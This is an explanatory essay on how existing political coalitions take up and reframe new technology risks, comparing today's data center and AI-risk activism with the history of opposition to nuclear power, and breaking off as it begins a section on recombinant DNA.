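# How Existing Political Coalitions Absorb and Reshape Emerging Technology Risks

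## How a new risk acquires political owners

The people who first warn about a new technology seldom turn the warning into law themselves. Existing movements, parties and interest groups take it up, connect it to aims they already have, and often demand something different from what the first people to worry wanted. Nuclear power, genetic engineering, genetically modified crops, nanotechnology, automation and artificial intelligence have all raised such alarms, and the political results have varied.

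Groups with different concerns may oppose the same proposed data center, a large building full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. One group objects to the water it would use, another fears for the jobs that AI may replace, and a third believes that more powerful AI could kill everyone. This example is a composite, but Spotlight PA (2026) similarly reported that people join the same local fight because of light pollution, greenhouse gases or existential fears about AI. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) describes how the research group Social Change Lab set out to test 11 arguments against AI, ranging from environmental damage and job losses to human extinction.

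In July 2026, protesters in Kenilworth, New Jersey, shouted "We want water, not AI!", according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. A residents' group led the protest against a planned $1.8 billion data center complex. It was part of a national day of action organized by Humans First, a right-wing nonprofit whose website, Spitfire News found, is full of material on American heritage, child safety and parents' rights. The protesters all opposed the same project, but a cooling system that needed little water would answer only some objections to a data center, and moving the project to another state would make no difference to someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction.

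### Terms

The *original concern* is how the people who first raised a danger described it, before a wider movement took it up. That description has no special authority, because they may have misjudged the danger, and a later coalition may notice a real harm that they missed.

*Absorption* occurs when an existing coalition takes up a new risk and ties it to aims the coalition already had. A *coalition* here is a lasting alliance of movements, parties, interest groups and voters that act together on several issues. Absorption does not imply bad faith. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes a stalled climate movement finding new energy in local fights against data centers. Climate activists had reason to object to facilities that pollute and use large amounts of power long before anyone asked them about AI.

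*Crowding out* happens when absorption reduces the attention, money, demands or legal provisions devoted to the original concern. Causation is hard to show, because worry about extinction could fade for other reasons in the same years that worry about electricity bills grows. For AI, the dispute is mostly about whether campaigns over *present harms* crowd out *catastrophic-risk advocacy*. Present harms are damage attributed to systems already in use, such as bias, job loss, harm to children and the local effects of data centers. Catastrophic-risk advocacy is campaigning to prevent AI from causing mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

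Critics of a coalition tend to say that it has "captured" an issue. Political scientists and economists use that word for an industry that gains control of the agency that should regulate it, so it implies that the coalition took the issue from its rightful owner and that something was lost. Whether there was a loss needs to be investigated, because people who raise an alarm often seek a larger movement to adopt it, and that movement may win them a law they could not have won alone.

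### Why existing coalitions take up new risks

When a risk is new, usually few people besides specialists press for action on it. The people it threatens may be everyone, or people not yet born, and they are not organized. The economist Mancur Olson gave the general reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965): when everybody would share a benefit whether or not they helped obtain it, each person has little reason to contribute. Established movements solved this problem years ago. They have members, donors, lawyers and staff, and they need new campaigns to keep them all busy.

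They also have ready *frames*. A frame is an account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) explains why blame matters. Citizens and leaders treat a bad condition as a public problem only once they see it as caused by human action and open to human remedy. The chapter also says that framing has its strongest effects on unfamiliar and technically difficult issues, and much weaker effects where people already have partisan or ideological commitments. A new technology is therefore easiest to frame early, before most people have a view of it, which gives an advantage to groups that already have an explanation and someone to blame.

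Some framings of a risk also resonate more than others. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that frames matched protesters' own views more closely when they blamed a specific person or organization, and when they appealed to everyday life rather than being abstract, technical or distant. A noisy data center run by a known company fits that description better than human extinction caused by some future AI system. The study covered people who had already joined a protest, so it is weaker evidence about the wider public.

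The best-known account of how organizations connect their message to what people already believe comes from sociology. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, studied two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements, and named four processes. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, later reviewed the research on each:

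- *Bridging* links frames that are compatible but have had no connection. West German activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this with peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor groups.
- *Amplification* strengthens a value or belief that the audience already holds. A campaign that presents AI chatbots as a matter of protecting children is relying on a value that parents had before chatbots existed.
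- *Extension* stretches an organization's frame to cover matters outside its main interest that potential supporters care about, as when a group worried about extinction starts to campaign on electricity prices.
- *Transformation* replaces an old understanding with a new one. A Black feminist collective tried this when it set out to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape.

Snow and his colleagues studied this from the perspective of an organization seeking recruits. In absorption, the specialists who found a new risk often become the recruits instead, as a large movement extends its frame to cover that risk. Extension can cause problems in either case. Benford and Snow report that it has set off disputes within movements over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In the American labor movement between 1866 and 1886, ordinary members extended the frame in ways their leaders disliked.

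Reframing a risk tends to change what people demand, because blaming a particular cause narrows the range of remedies that seem reasonable. Groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s shared a fear of nuclear war but fought bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. A person who blames the defense industry and a person who blames the Soviet Union will ask Congress for different things. Benford also found that when activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, they felt less able to do anything about it, so they spoke of duty instead. This sense of powerlessness, along with their small numbers, gives people who campaign against a catastrophe a reason to welcome allies with smaller and more winnable fights.

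Framing does not fully explain which view of an issue prevails. According to a study by Valocchi that Benford and Snow discuss, the integrationist "rights" frame prevailed in the civil rights movement because of who controlled funding and whom political elites favored or repressed, not because of its appeal to the public. Who provided the funding is also relevant whenever a coalition absorbs a new risk.

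Political parties also have an incentive to claim new risks. The political scientist John Petrocik set out the theory of *issue ownership* in a 1996 article on American presidential elections. It holds that voters trust one party more than the other on a given subject, largely because of the party's record and the groups it represents. Democrats have usually had the advantage on social welfare, and Republicans on crime and defense. Candidates gain more by making the election about subjects on which voters already trust them than by changing voters' minds. Neither party owns a new technology, so each has an incentive to present it as a case of something it does own. For example, according to Spotlight PA, Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs, found that Republican officials often object to data centers because of tax incentives and strain on the electric grid, while Democrats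 focus on environmental effects and resource use. Advocates can use the same flexibility to move an issue into a friendlier *policy subsystem*, meaning the officials, groups and experts who regularly make policy in one field. This has happened with AI in American party politics.

### Values and interests

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued, more radically, that because nobody can worry about every danger, people select which ones to worry about in ways that support their groups' way of life. Defenders of hierarchy worry about disorder, and believers in free markets worry about threats to the market. Egalitarian voluntary groups can't compel members to stay, and an outside enemy helps hold them together, so they tend to worry about hidden, irreversible contamination by large corporations and governments. On this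 account, a group takes up a technological risk because the risk confirms what the group already thought about who is corrupt.

Critics of the antinuclear movement called nuclear power a *surrogate issue*, one that people argue about partly because it represents a deeper disagreement. An opponent of data centers quoted in In These Times' *Everybody Hates Data Centers* describes that fight in a similar way, saying it is about utilities, humming noises and water, but even more about how "Big Tech has continually extracted with no punishment".

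The theory tries to explain why a group chose a danger, which does not settle whether the danger is real. An egalitarian group can be right that a chemical plant is dangerous. The theory has also found only moderate support in surveys. In the 1990s, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that measures of these cultural outlooks accounted for only a small part of the differences in how much risk people perceived. The theory may still describe organizations better than individuals, since organizations have to keep their members.

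The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists" examines the interests behind regulation, using laws that close liquor stores on Sundays as its model. Baptists publicly support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them quietly, because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. The two groups need never meet. Yandle argued that a regulation lasts better when it has both a respectable public argument and somebody who profits from it. Those profits also shape what the law says. Sunday closing laws stop legal sales but don't ban drinking. For a new technology, the model suggests looking past speeches to the details of the rules, such as a license so expensive that only the largest firms can afford it. A warning about catastrophe could supply the moral argument for such a rule, whether or not the rule made the catastrophe less likely.

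### Whether concerns compete or help each other

When a coalition takes up a new risk, the original concern may suffer because the coalition's other concerns use up the available attention, or it may gain from the coalition's strength. Serious research supports both expectations.

Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other places where a society discusses its problems have a limited "carrying capacity", since there are only so many pages or days of hearings. Problems compete for this space. Those that supply sustained drama do better, and success in one arena feeds success in another. Definitions of the same problem also compete, and come in successive waves. If that is right, the view of AI as a water problem competes with the view of AI as an extinction problem, even when the same people worry about both.

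David Meyer and Nancy Whittier reached a more hopeful result in "Social Movement Spillover" (1994), which studied how the women's movement influenced the American peace movement of the 1980s. Feminist ideas, tactics, leaders and ways of organizing passed into the peace movement through formal coalitions, overlapping communities, shared personnel and changes that feminists had already brought about in politics. Benford and Snow give another example, in which the gay and lesbian movement borrowed from the women's movement the idea that all its members are at risk at all times, and used it to make violence against gay people a recognized social problem.

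The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a limited arena can still give more attention to AI as a whole. If newspapers went from printing 100 articles a year on AI, 40 of them about extinction, to printing 500, 100 of them about extinction, the share about extinction would fall from 40 to 20 percent even as the number of such articles rose. Researchers would report crowding out if they measured only the share and spillover if they counted only the articles. Meyer and Whittier's evidence also has a gap. They showed that one movement changed another, but a movement can take on new people and ideas while its original demand loses priority.

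Whether a coalition takes up a new risk may depend a good deal on how broad its shared frame is. In Chile, the left's frame in the 1950s and 1960s covered only working-class issues and left out feminism. The later call for a "return to democracy" was broad enough for feminists to organize within it. The German sociologists Gerhards and Rucht proposed that a frame covering more problems can mobilize more groups, provided that people can plausibly see the problems as connected. Water use is fairly easy to connect with electricity bills, but connecting either to human extinction is harder, and a coalition may not try.

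### How to tell what happened

Four measures make it possible to compare cases that differ as much as reactors and chatbots.

*Attention* is the simplest. It includes news coverage, opinion polls and speeches, counted both as amounts and as shares, for the reason just given. *Demands* are what campaigners ask for, and the test is whether meeting them would reduce the original danger. A moratorium, a temporary halt to a technology or its construction, can serve several concerns at once, but whether it does depends largely on the conditions for lifting it. If a county will allow construction again once a water study is complete, the halt does little for anyone worried about losing control of AI. *Law* means the provisions in statutes, regulations and treaties. Earlier drafts are valuable because they can show what was dropped and at whose request.

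The last measure is how many researchers, officials and campaigners still work on the original concern, and how much money they have. Public attention is a poor guide to this. Hudson's *Celebrity status* reproduces Geels and Penna's summary of Hilgartner and Bosk, which distinguishes a few problems with celebrity status from a larger number that professionals, activists and interest groups keep alive with modest public notice, and from the majority, which stay at the margins. A laboratory safety office can keep working on a concern for decades after it leaves the front pages, and a concern can remain a popular talking point after the last person with a budget for it has moved on.

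Even a clear decline on all four measures would not prove crowding out, because at least three other things could have caused it. The danger may have proved small, in which case evidence against it should have appeared before the decline, and people with no stake in the coalition should have lost interest too. Or experts may have excluded the concern before any movement had much influence, by leaving it out of an official assessment or treating it as unserious. Timing can often distinguish this from crowding out, but not always. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency handled ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, in 1984. The public was anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also putting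 significant amounts of the chemical into the air. From the start, officials, journalists and the public heard about cancer from food and water but nothing about the air. Experts excluded the airborne exposure, but they were responding to an existing public worry when they chose what to focus on.

The original concern may also have faded because of outside events. An accident, a war or a recession can shift attention from one danger to another without any coalition planning it. Scientists' warnings about global warming drew little public notice until the extraordinary heat and drought of the American summer of 1988. Comparing countries is most useful for testing this explanation. If the concern faded at the same time in a country where no coalition had absorbed it, absorption probably did not make it fade.

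## Nuclear power in the United States and Western Europe

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany has closed all its reactors. Opponents organized in both countries in the 1970s, as they did across much of Western Europe and North America. In the United States, the people who first described the danger, before protesters did, mostly worked for the nuclear program or advised it.

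The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran that program, and from 1954 Congress expected it both to promote commercial reactors and to protect the public from them. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked the AEC for permission to build a fast breeder, an advanced and little-tested type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found that there was not enough information to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. The commissioners voted three to one to approve construction anyway, and refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces much of the AEC's later loss of credibility to its double role as promoter and regulator.

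Most Americans first heard about radiation because of bombs. American, Soviet and British atmospheric tests spread fallout far from the explosions, and in the late 1950s scientists disagreed openly about how much harm small doses did. People then began to object to practices they had previously ignored, including the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea, which the Atomic Energy Commission had allowed for more than a decade. Protests against planned power plants followed, at Ravenswood in New York City and at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault, and helped to stop both projects. The two original concerns were therefore radiation from nuclear weapons and an accident that would release the contents of a reactor's core.

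### The emergency cooling hearings

Concern about accidents grew as reactors got larger. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its core continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel will melt. Engineers had relied on the containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, to hold in any radioactive material that escaped. By the late 1960s, utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had experience running one much above 200. The AEC's safety advisers had also realized by then that the molten core of such a large reactor might break through containment. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which engineers had barely tested.

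In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. The core of a power reactor is 12 feet long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break that had drained the coolant. The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the result did not prove the system would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised it, and in June 1971 it issued interim safety criteria before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

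The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, attacked the criteria as vague. Other critics called for a moratorium on licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then operating. The AEC responded with public hearings that began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The hearings led to small but important changes in the criteria and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed. In September 1972, 60 environmental groups asked Congress for a thorough study of reactor safety, with emergency cooling among their main worries, according to the chronology *This Day in History*. By then, a national movement shared a doubt that a few advisers had raised in 1966.

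### Why environmentalists changed their minds

Environmentalists were at first more open to nuclear power. Coal plants were polluting the air, and a leading conservationist said in 1967 that most of his colleagues might welcome nuclear plants. Then a dispute arose over waste heat. Power plants use river or lake water to condense steam and return it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which can harm fish, and nuclear plants released more waste heat than coal plants did. The AEC maintained that it had legal authority only over radiation, and it opposed bills to extend that authority to waste heat unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions. The dispute died out after utilities built cooling towers and ponds, but Walker and Wellock write that by then it had turned environmentalists' ambivalence into strong opposition.

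Other complaints followed quickly. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that exposing every American to the permitted dose of radiation would give 17,000 more people cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought these estimates were far too high, partly because the whole country could never receive the dose allowed at a plant's fence. The AEC nonetheless proposed design objectives in 1971 that cut permissible releases about a hundredfold. In July of that year, environmental groups also won a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which accused the AEC of neglecting a new law that required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions.

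Opposition to nuclear power was a fairly pure case of absorption. The environmental movement already wanted clean water and had new laws to help secure it, and the possibility of a meltdown became one of several charges against nuclear plants. The sociologist Allan Mazur, quoted in *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* (1993), compared the nuclear controversy to a surfer who rides one large national issue after another, first fallout, then the environment, then energy.

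The consumer movement joined next. Ralph Nader, known for attacking the safety record of American car companies, brought nuclear critics together in Washington in 1974 at a conference called Critical Mass. In 1976, voters in seven states rejected ballot measures to restrict nuclear power. But that year California's legislature banned new plants, regardless of their meltdown risk, until the federal government approved a way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently.

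### Wyhl, Seabrook and the Greens

In West Germany the decisive fight took place at Wyhl, a wine-growing village on the Rhine. Local winegrowers, many of them conservative voters, feared that vapor from a planned reactor's cooling towers would cause fog and spoil their grapes. In February 1975 they occupied the building site. Police cleared it two days later, but the following weekend a crowd of about 28,000 arrived and retook it. Students from Freiburg joined the winegrowers, as did left-wing groups and people from the French side of the river who had just campaigned against a lead factory. They held the site for months. In 1977 a Freiburg court revoked the building permit because the design had no protection against the reactor's pressure vessel bursting, a risk unrelated to the winegrowers' concern about their grapes. A higher court later reversed the ruling, but the plant was never built.

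American activists took Wyhl as their model at Seabrook, New Hampshire. In 1976 they formed the Clamshell Alliance, named after the clams that local people expected the plant's discharged water to harm. Coastal residents were joined by Quaker pacifists, feminists and former anti-Vietnam War activists, who brought civil disobedience and the practice of making every decision by consensus in small groups. In the spring of 1977 about 2,000 people occupied the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them. By then the alliance wanted to end nuclear power everywhere and replace it with solar energy and conservation under local control, a demand that no improvement to the emergency cooling system could have satisfied. When its leaders agreed in 1978 to hold a legal rally instead of another occupation, members who preferred direct action felt betrayed, and the group soon split.

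Citizens' groups from the West German reactor protests founded the Green party in January 1980, together with feminists, peace activists, former Maoists and conservative environmentalists. The best-known conservative, Herbert Gruhl, who had sat in parliament as a Christian Democrat, left within about a year because he thought the party had moved too far left. The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983 on a program that opposed new American missiles as well as reactors. Their members of parliament, who also argued about NATO, included people who had marched eight years earlier with the winegrowers trying to keep one plant out of their valley.

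### How the news framed the reactor

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced these arguments through American network television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 to the 1980s. They concentrated on events that forced commentators to explain what nuclear power meant, including President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, the Seabrook occupation and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

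Gamson and Modigliani identified seven frames for nuclear power, which they called "packages". *Progress* presented nuclear power as a way to use a potentially world-destroying force for peace and prosperity. *Energy independence* was the supporters' answer to the 1973 Arab oil embargo. Opponents used *soft paths* to call for small, decentralized and ecologically gentle sources of energy, *public accountability* to blame profit-seeking companies and the officials who protected them, and *not cost effective* to argue that reactors were a bad investment. In *runaway*, nuclear power was a force that people had unleashed and could no longer control. *Devil's bargain* combined *progress* and *runaway*: people had accepted real benefits and would later suffer terribly for it.

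For two decades, the media presented nuclear power almost entirely as progress. The breeder reactor near Detroit that the AEC's advisers had warned about in 1956 partly melted in October 1966, but the national media paid little attention. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, journalists had other ways to interpret the accident. Time put the plant on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how "public accountability" and "runaway" became the main interpretations of the accident, and Chernobyl later strengthened both.

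The soft paths frame, which was closest to what the Clamshell Alliance wanted, hardly appeared in the media that Gamson and Modigliani studied. Journalists reported what the movement said about danger and dishonest officials but mostly ignored the rest, so its larger program for society did not displace the safety issue in the news. Opponents were saying more than journalists reported, and Olds stresses in *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis on three decades of antinuclear rhetoric, that much of this rhetoric existed outside the media.

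Gamson and Modigliani treated the media and the public as two systems that each construct meaning, and did not claim that one simply controlled the other. But the history of the frames helped them explain why support for nuclear power had started to fall before Three Mile Island, and why people who favored nuclear power in general often opposed a plant near their own homes.

### Was nuclear power a surrogate issue?

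Some critics thought the movement's talk of safety expressed other concerns. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, argued that certain elite groups' worry about new technologies was partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society. They used surveys in which members of leadership groups rated the safety of nuclear plants from 1 to 7. The share who chose 5 or higher ranged from 98.7 percent of nuclear energy experts to 6.4 percent of people representing public interest groups, according to *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint*. Rothman and Lichter also combined nine answers on other subjects into a measure of liberalism and five into a measure of alienation. These two measures explained attitudes to nuclear power better than any background characteristic, and only sex came close.

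The same research project surveyed the people who made or influenced nuclear policy. In October 1980 researchers sent a 14-page questionnaire to 472 of them and received 274 replies, of which 127 came from the nuclear industry and only 12 from the heads of environmental and antinuclear groups. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, published the results in 1983:

| Share of respondents who ... | Activists (12) | Industry (127) |
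|---|---|---|
| called accidental release of radioactivity a very serious problem | 83% | 1% |
| called emergency systems a very serious problem | 92% | 9% |
| called the spread of nuclear weapons a very serious problem | 92% | 12% |
| thought moral considerations very important | 83% | 20% |
| thought economic considerations very important | 58% | 82% |
| thought engineering considerations very important | 50% | 87% |
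| thought scientific considerations very important | 33% | 30% |

Cohen and Lichter concluded that activists treated nuclear power as a moral issue and that technical evidence would not move them. The figures support the first claim but give weaker support to the second, since activists were slightly more likely than industry executives to call scientific considerations very important, though much less likely to say so of engineering. Most of the activists rated 11 of 13 listed problems as very serious, from which Cohen and Lichter inferred that the activists' opposition might have caused their fears, rather than their fears causing their opposition. That is possible, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. The researchers had also picked the 12 activists because they led environmental or antinuclear organizations, and someone who thought reactors were safe would have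 been unlikely to hold such a job.

Just after Chernobyl, Lichter and Rothman reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* that 1,000 leading scientists and engineers endorsed the safety of American plants by about six to one. They contrasted this with television news from 1970 to 1983, where critics of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by more than five to one among the experts cited. The gap is fair evidence that viewers got a misleading idea of what most scientists thought. Near-unanimity among nuclear energy experts is less informative, because people who considered reactors unsafe had a good reason to choose another career.

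*Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (Helm, Rothman and Lichter, 1988) is an exchange over the claim that elites in the media and public interest groups misrepresented the dangers of nuclear energy as a substitute for criticizing capitalism directly. The political scientist Charles Helm disputed the claim, and Rothman and Lichter replied. Opinion surveys are poorly suited to proving such a claim about motives.

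Rothman and Lichter's measure of liberalism is also a problem. *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* points out that four of its nine questions concerned business or capitalism and another concerned the environment. People who distrust large companies will naturally have less faith in a dangerous technology that large companies run. Their distrust may be a reason for thinking the technology unsafe, rather than a hidden quarrel. The AEC's handling of the cooling tests gave them some grounds for that distrust.

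Plutzer et al. (1998), in *Ideology and Elites Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, put the theory to a better test, with random samples of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers. If Rothman and Lichter were right, ideology should have affected journalists' judgments of safety but not scientists'. It affected the judgments of all three groups. A small difference between the professions remained after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Politics therefore does affect people's views of technological risk, as the theory held, but this includes the people the theory had exempted, those who thought the risk was low.

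Activists brought wider commitments to the nuclear debate. Lindell, Earle and Perry (1980), in *Social Issues and Energy Alternatives*, questioned members of 17 American groups and found that nuclear opponents gave more importance to the environment and social justice, while supporters gave more to the economy and crime. But the opponents also saw significant risks in coal and oil, which suggests a general worry about pollution as much as hostility to one industry. Hostility to capitalism also does not explain why French protesters fought a state-owned reactor program.

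Ordinary people probably learned from elites how nuclear power related to their values. Political scientists call nuclear power a hard issue because it is too technical for most people to connect to their basic beliefs unaided. Using a survey from 1989 and 1990, *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* found that the public understood nuclear power in terms of the values that elites and the media had attached to it, and that people who followed politics closely were the most divided along those lines. This evidence suggests that coalitions partly create surrogate issues. Voters' opinions of business predict their opinions of nuclear reactors only after years of argument.

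### Four democracies

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares similar anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It attributes their very different results to how open each political system was to new demands and how well each government could carry out policy. The American and Swedish systems were open, so opponents mostly used hearings, lawsuits and elections. The French and West German systems were more closed, and opponents more often confronted the authorities at building sites. France had a strong central administration and a state-owned utility, and it built most of the plants it planned. In West Germany and the United States, courts, state governments and utilities could each hold up a project, and many projects stalled.

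Working inside the system and confronting it were never completely separate strategies. The campaign at Wyhl both occupied the site and went to court. Hilson's *Critiquing Kitschelt* re-examines Kitschelt's treatment of lawsuits as an inside strategy.

The parties that took up the issue varied as much as the institutions. In Sweden it was the Centre Party, originally a farmers' party. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976 after campaigning against reactors, and his coalition broke up over them two years later. After a referendum in 1980, parliament resolved to close every reactor by 2010, but later governments dropped that promise. French opponents had hoped for help from the Socialists, who criticized the nuclear program while out of power. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, his government canceled a bitterly contested plant at Plogoff in Brittany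 but continued building others.

German opponents of nuclear power had their own party, the Greens, which could not drop the issue without losing its reason to exist. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998 as the junior partner of the Social Democrats, and in 2002 the coalition passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the decision months later, after three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan. Germany closed its last three plants in April 2023.

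Germany's nuclear phase-out removed the danger that the anti-nuclear movement had organized against, a reactor accident. But it worsened an older danger, air pollution, in a way the movement's founders had not considered. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity that Germany lost through the closures after 2011, and that deaths from air pollution made up most of the resulting harm to society.

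### Safety, weapons and the collapse in orders

American safety rules tightened considerably after the accident at Three Mile Island, which is the best evidence against crowding out. A relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Operators, confused by their instruments, cut the emergency cooling to a trickle although it was working. About half the core melted. Containment held and very little radiation got out, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's safety duties in 1975, stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980. It set stricter standards for training and licensing operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, began to study small failures and opened an office to learn from malfunctions at other plants. Utilities also had to draw up plans for evacuating everyone within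 10 miles.

Most of these rules came from the accident at Three Mile Island, and the movement can claim only part of the credit. It had helped bring about the separate regulator, although President Nixon wanted one mainly to speed up licensing. In the long fight over emergency cooling, critics and officials had argued about the rupture of a large pipe, but the failure at Three Mile Island began with a small valve. The experts were at least as responsible for this error as the protesters, since the AEC and the industry had both assumed that a large break was the most likely cause of an accident.

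Opponents soon also used the evacuation rule to try to stop plants from opening. The NRC could not force state governments to take part in emergency planning. New York refused to cooperate over the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Massachusetts refused over the Seabrook plant. Shoreham never entered commercial service, and Seabrook opened years late. Whether this served the original concern depends on whether one believes that Long Island could not be evacuated in time, which was Governor Mario Cuomo's view.

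The movement against reactors did not cause the decline in concern about nuclear weapons, which happened long before anyone occupied a reactor site. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere. Fallout stopped making news, and the peace movement turned to the Vietnam War. Many activists later linked weapons and reactors. The coalition Mobilization for Survival campaigned against both from 1977, and in the 1980 survey 11 of the 12 activist leaders called the spread of nuclear weapons a very serious problem with nuclear power.

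The nuclear freeze campaign revived the weapons issue. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. This simple demand drew support from churches, doctors, town meetings and many people in the movement against reactors, which lost members and attention as a result. In June 1982 several hundred thousand people or more gathered in New York's Central Park, and that November voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot.

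Leading Democrats took up the freeze but weakened it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution with an amendment that would have ended a freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile of the kind a freeze would have stopped. This is a better example of crowding out than any in the history of reactors, because the party gave up much of what the freeze demanded while keeping its name, even though the danger had not decreased.

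Cohen and Lichter began their article by blaming the lack of reactor orders on the rise of activists, citizens and journalists over experts. The timing does not fit this explanation well. American utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when electricity use was doubling about every 10 years. After the 1973 oil embargo, growth in demand fell by more than half, interest rates rose, and utilities had more plants on order than they could pay for or use. They canceled coal plants as well as reactors. They placed their last reactor orders of the era in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. A letter in Physics Today's *Nuclear Power's Costs and Perils* likewise argues that cost mattered more than the accident, because nuclear power could not compete with fossil fuels at its full cost.

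Cost and politics are hard to separate completely, because lawsuits, hearings and new safety rules lengthened construction, and every extra year added interest. But delays had begun before the anti-nuclear movement was strong. Between 1965 and 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory caseload grew by about 600 percent while its staff grew by about 50 percent, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Weak demand and high costs are enough to explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, but opposition does more to explain why they delayed or abandoned particular plants they had already started.

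### Support returns

Concern about climate change led some former opponents of nuclear power to support it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition* describes how many elites who worried about the climate reconsidered nuclear power as they saw how hard it would be to cut emissions. In 2020 the Democratic Party's platform endorsed nuclear power for the first time in nearly half a century. In 2024 Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing, with only two senators voting against it.

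Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) found that 77 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy, equaling the record, while 23 percent opposed it, only 5 percent strongly. In Bisconti Research's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025), 64 percent agreed that the country should definitely build more plants, up from 47 percent in 1998. The nuclear industry's trade association has sponsored Bisconti's polls for many years, and the Pew Research Center found lower support in 2025, with about 59 percent in favor of more plants, including a majority of Republicans and a slimmer majority of Democrats. General approval may also count for less when a company proposes an actual site. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) identified public opposition as one of the main obstacles to new American plants.

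Demand for electricity to run AI has since given both the industry and the government a more urgent reason to build reactors. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The agreement was meant to let the owner restart the reactor. Google and Amazon backed companies that design small reactors. People who fight data centers over electricity bills may therefore also face the nuclear industry, which earlier activists thought they had defeated.

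In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that aimed to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050 and named AI as one of the uses for it. One order gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. American radiation experts had adopted that assumption in 1946, before the fallout controversy or any movement against reactors.

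## Dangerous laboratory research, from recombinant DNA to gain-of-function experiments

Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which tried to keep its cooling tests quiet, the molecular biologists who began to worry about genetic engineering in the same years published their doubts in leading journals and asked colleagues to stop certain experiments.

The worry was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. A scientist can splice a gene from a virus or an animal into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid then copies the foreign gene each time it divides. Biologists had long known that DNA recombines within a species, as *A Controversy On Tape* explains, but moving genes between species was new.

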